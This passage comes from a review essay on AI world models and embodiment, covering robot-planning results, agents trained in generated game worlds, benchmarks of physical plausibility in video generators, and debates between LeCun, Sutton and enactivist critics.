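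They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that copies human demonstrations, after fine-tuning Octo on data from the same collection.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
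| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system that had never operated in those rooms. For the last two tasks, however, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the program never had to work out that it must grasp the object before moving it. Without these photographs, its plans would have to be longer, and its prediction errors would build up.

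In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with an early version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, after training it on the same kind of robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each move and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is the most direct evidence in favour of predicting representations, since a planner has to evaluate many possible futures and generating video for each is slow. The comparison was not quite fair, because Cosmos could compare only 80 candidates at a time and the developers of its rival adapted it for the test.

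### Agents in generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 takes the opposite approach and generates the full image. From a text description or a first image, it creates a scene that a user can move around in with a keyboard and mouse. Agents can use the same controls, so the model can give them an unlimited number of places to practise.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that DeepMind has tried in such worlds. The team started with a version of Gemini, Google's language model, which can also process images. They trained it further on recordings of people playing video games, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Its input is the screen image a player would see, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements as text.

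SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in the games it trained on and came close to experienced human players. Without the extra training, the small version of Gemini succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the tasks and a larger one at 7.0 per cent, even after the team had worked on the instructions. The team concluded that competence at acting does not emerge from training on text and images at the current scale. This supports part of the embodiment objection, and it comes from a company that builds language models. However, the training added the skill with fairly little loss of the model's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 15 per cent lower than the original model on a mathematics test and 20 per cent lower on a science test, in relative terms.

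The agent then practised in Genie 3 without human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy of Gemini scored a video of each attempt out of 100. The agent trained on the better attempts in city scenes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

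Since Gemini scored both the practice and the test, some of the gain may reflect what Gemini tends to score highly. ASKA, a Viking survival game new to the agent, provided firmer evidence. After the same kind of self-directed practice, and with a person telling it what to do next, the agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had before.

Nobody at DeepMind had to decide what a candy store contains, so Dreyfus's complaint about micro-worlds applies less to SIMA 2's practice than to an agent's practice in Crafter. But Gemini chose the tasks, and the generated scene was still a stand-in for a real shop. If the generator gets something wrong, the agent will learn the mistake, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did when it learned to make simulated fireballs vanish. Such mistakes hardly matter for finding a lollipop but would matter a great deal for learning to catch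 one.

### What the generators get wrong about physics

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have tried to measure such mistakes since early 2025, when *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ test. The researchers filmed 66 real experiments, each twice from three angles. A model receives the opening of a video, or only the opening's last frame, along with a text description, and has to generate the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the match between the two recordings sets the highest score one could reasonably expect.

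The original study concluded that models might learn some physical principles from observation alone, but that significant challenges remained. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) notes that recent models are much better than those in that study.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found faults in the test. Of the test's 198 scored films, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the team corrected these and changed how the test combines its scores, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six models, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. The paper also found that OpenAI's Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so scores for models that companies run on their own servers may soon be out of date.

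Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid reference films altogether. They choose quantities whose ratio the laws of physics fix, whatever the scale of the picture. For example, if someone throws a ball at 45 degrees with speed $v$, and air resistance is negligible, its greatest height $H$ and the distance $R$ at which it returns to its starting height are

$$H = \frac{v^2 \sin^2 45^\circ}{2g} = \frac{v^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2 \sin 90^\circ}{g} = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

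The speed and the strength of gravity $g$ cancel, so $H/R$ must be one quarter. A program can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing how far away the camera is.

Each of the 40 tasks has such a criterion, and larger errors lower the score more. In one task, two pendulums differ in length, and the square of the ratio of their periods should equal the ratio of their lengths. If one is four times as long as the other, its swing should take twice as long. A video in which it takes only one and a half times as long would score about 0.31 out of 1.

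Physics counts for 85 per cent of the total score. The other 15 per cent depends on whether the objects stay visible and continuous, and a video that fails this check gets nothing for physics. Gao and colleagues tested eight models in October 2026. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, at 57.8 out of 100, and Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA designed with robots in mind, scored 42.5.

| Scene | What should happen | Best model | Worst model |
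|---|---|---|---|
| Water in connected vessels | The levels become equal | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Two spheres with the same charge | They push each other apart | 98.3 | 10.9 |
| Light hitting a mirror | It leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| A falling object | The distance grows with the square of the time | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Two equal masses colliding | Their total momentum stays the same | 26.1 | 5.0 |
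| Floating ice melting with a stone inside | The stone sinks and the water level drops | 15.0 | 0.0 |

The best score for the melting ice came entirely from the visibility check, because no model got any of the physics right. Every video of a falling object passed that check, but the average score was only 26.6, so the models can show a ball falling smoothly and still get its acceleration wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest that models do better where the outcome is a stable arrangement, such as level water. One explanation is that the models have learned more about how scenes usually end than about the process that leads there.

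These scores deserve some trust, because animations the researchers computed from the correct equations averaged 97.5. People are a less useful check, because human judges comparing two videos of the same scene agreed with one another only 57 per cent of the time. The test's ordering matched a human judge's 52 per cent of the time.

The two approaches to video can also work together. *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes WMReward, a method that generates several videos and uses V-JEPA 2's prediction error to choose the most plausible one.

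### Tests of what happens when someone acts

Neither physics test can show whether a successful model has learned a law or has merely seen many similar clips, and neither requires the model to relate events to anyone's actions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to address both problems in *ENACT*, which tests vision-language models (models that process images and text). They took recordings of simulated robots doing 29 household activities and picked out moments when something changed, such as the robot grasping a drill. In one task, the model sees the first image and an ordered list of actions, and has to put the later images in order. In the other, it sees the images in order and has to put the actions in order.

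With three images and the first already in place, a guess is right about half the time. The table gives the share of neighbouring steps in the right order.

| | 3 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordering images | 84.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5, ordering actions | 86.3% | 55.3% |
| People, ordering images | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| People, ordering actions | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Every model got worse as the sequences grew longer, while people did not. Most models were also better at naming the actions that had produced a series of images than at predicting the images that a series of actions would produce. Wang and colleagues think this is because the models are better at reasoning in words about the past than at simulating what they would see. The best models they tested date from 2025, so the gap between models and people may have shrunk since.

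The models followed the actions of the robot's right hand better than those of its left, and GPT-5 mini's scores fell when the camera's height or field of view was unlike a human eye's. Most people are right-handed and hold a camera near their face. In this sense the models carry a trace of the bodies of the people who took the pictures they were trained on.

ENACT's models put pictures in order but did not act. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in charge of a small robot with two wheels and a camera. After each photograph, the model wrote a short explanation and chose to drive forwards, reverse or turn. Asked to find and touch a toy penguin, it succeeded in four of five trials. In one trial, the robot drove past the penguin, which disappeared from the left of the picture. The model inferred that the toy must be to its left and turned that way. Later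 in the same run, it lost the penguin again and went after another one in the distance.

GPT-5.1 fully succeeded at knocking over the toy penguin in two of five trials. After one collision, it reversed to check whether the toy had fallen and, since it had not, hit it again. Spinelli and Martins argue that these results challenge the view that such intelligence requires a body.

Spinelli and Martins's result counts against the view that a system can't steer a body without having learned in one. It is consistent with Gemini's poor scores in video games, because the robot waited for each decision and had only three kinds of command, while the games required precise control and some tasks lasted only three seconds. But Spinelli and Martins ran only ten trials and did not compare GPT-5.1 with a simpler program. A critic can also say that the model borrowed the experience of people with bodies,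 who produced most of the text and images it learned from.

### Critics of language models who disagree with one another

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI, in Paris. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about a billion dollars and was still arguing in July 2026 that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. He claims that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has learned from all the text online.

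Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, is also betting on world models. According to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), she contrasts the statistical structure of text, which language models learn, with that of space and time. LeCun defines a world model more narrowly, as one that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", so a model that only renders beautiful scenes doesn't qualify.

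Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a different objection in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. As Rafiee and Sutton summarise it, an agent's data has to improve as the agent does, which is possible only if the agent gathers the data itself. A library or a million hours of video can't improve in this way. LeCun's example of a four-year-old supports Silver and Sutton better than it supports him, because children also grab things, drop them and find out which ones are hot.

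Agents built on language models now find new proofs that a computer can check, and they write and test working software. These results count against the claim that language models are a dead end. Louis Castricato, who had given up a doctorate on language models to found a world-model company, made a similar claim in June 2026, when he told the Associated Press that fundamental research on language models was essentially over.

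LeCun could reply that he has always granted that language models handle symbols well. That is consistent, but it makes his claim much narrower. If a system that can find new mathematical proofs lacks "real intelligence", the phrase must refer mainly to dealing with the physical world. Language models have a weaker record there, though SIMA 2, which has a language model at its core, counts against the idea that the two approaches exclude each other.

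These successes probably owe something to what Silver and Sutton recommend. Rafiee and Sutton complain that a language model can't evaluate its own output without an outside signal. In mathematics and programming, an agent can get that signal at any time by running a proof checker or a set of tests, and then try again. Like Etzioni's softbot Rodney, it acts inside a computer, and its actions there have real results. These agents therefore have coupling, and arguably a kind of contact, so they are not disembodied in every sense that critics have cared about.

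### Predicting a traffic light and stopping the traffic

The enactive objection to video models would remain even if the models got all their physics right. Its best-known example comes from *LLMs don't know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024). A program can learn the sequence of a traffic light, but someone who understands traffic lights can also press the button at the crossing, or step out and stop the cars. Rafiee and Sutton apply the example to video generators and call this a difference in kind.

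Part of the difference is the distinction statisticians draw between seeing and doing. At many crossings, drivers begin to edge forward just before their light turns green. A program trained on enough video of traffic could use the edging to predict the light, and would usually be right. But edging forward doesn't turn the light green, and the video alone gives the program little evidence of that. A driver could learn it by edging forward at the wrong moment and seeing the light stay red.

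World-model researchers have a good reply to this part. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the results of the robot's own actions, which is knowledge of how to intervene, and LeCun's definition of a world model requires this. Goddu, Noë and Thompson's example counts against a plain video generator, and Rafiee and Sutton themselves list world models among the frameworks that capture some of the link between acting and perceiving.

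The harder question is what a system can do when its predictions fail. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way "left" is for the arm, and it makes errors when the camera can't see the robot's base. Assran and colleagues manually tried camera positions until they found one that worked. An enactive agent would have moved its arm and watched where it went. Dreamer's robot arm came closer to this when it kept learning after sunlight had disrupted its view. Engineers therefore seem able to add the missing ability, at least in part, by letting a model keep learning from its own actions.

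Rafiee and Sutton give reinforcement learning more credit than any other kind of AI for this reason. In supervised learning, people provide the data and evaluate every answer. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data and evaluates its own behaviour, although the reward function comes from outside. They also criticize robotics for generally treating the body as an "implementation detail" that executes the policy's commands. They hold that perception depends on what a particular body can do, so this approach leaves out something essential.

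LeCun also wanted to avoid external rewards. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of slides on the 2022 paper, Wollowski (2024) quotes LeCun's aim of machines whose behaviour is "driven by intrinsic objectives". But an objective can be inside an agent and still be somebody else's choice, like the set points of the starving animal. V-JEPA 2-AC is further from the aim than the animal is, since it has no objective until a researcher gives it a photograph.

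*Embodied AI Agents*, a paper by Meta researchers, quotes the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's remark that he is his body, then extends the idea to smart glasses, which it regards as embodied from the wearer's perspective. It argues for world models on the grounds that models which predict the next word or pixel store too much detail and miss the information that reasoning and planning need. It also suggests that agents with rich senses might one day learn as people do. This answers engineers who wonder whether a robot needs a world model, but it doesn't address the enactive claim, because nothing in it requires that the agent's body matter to the agent.

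Rafiee and Sutton admit that their own side has unresolved questions. They ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and whether it would concern the battery, the hardware or the skills the agent has learned. They also ask whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied, but don't answer. Etzioni argued in 1993 that such an agent needs no robot.
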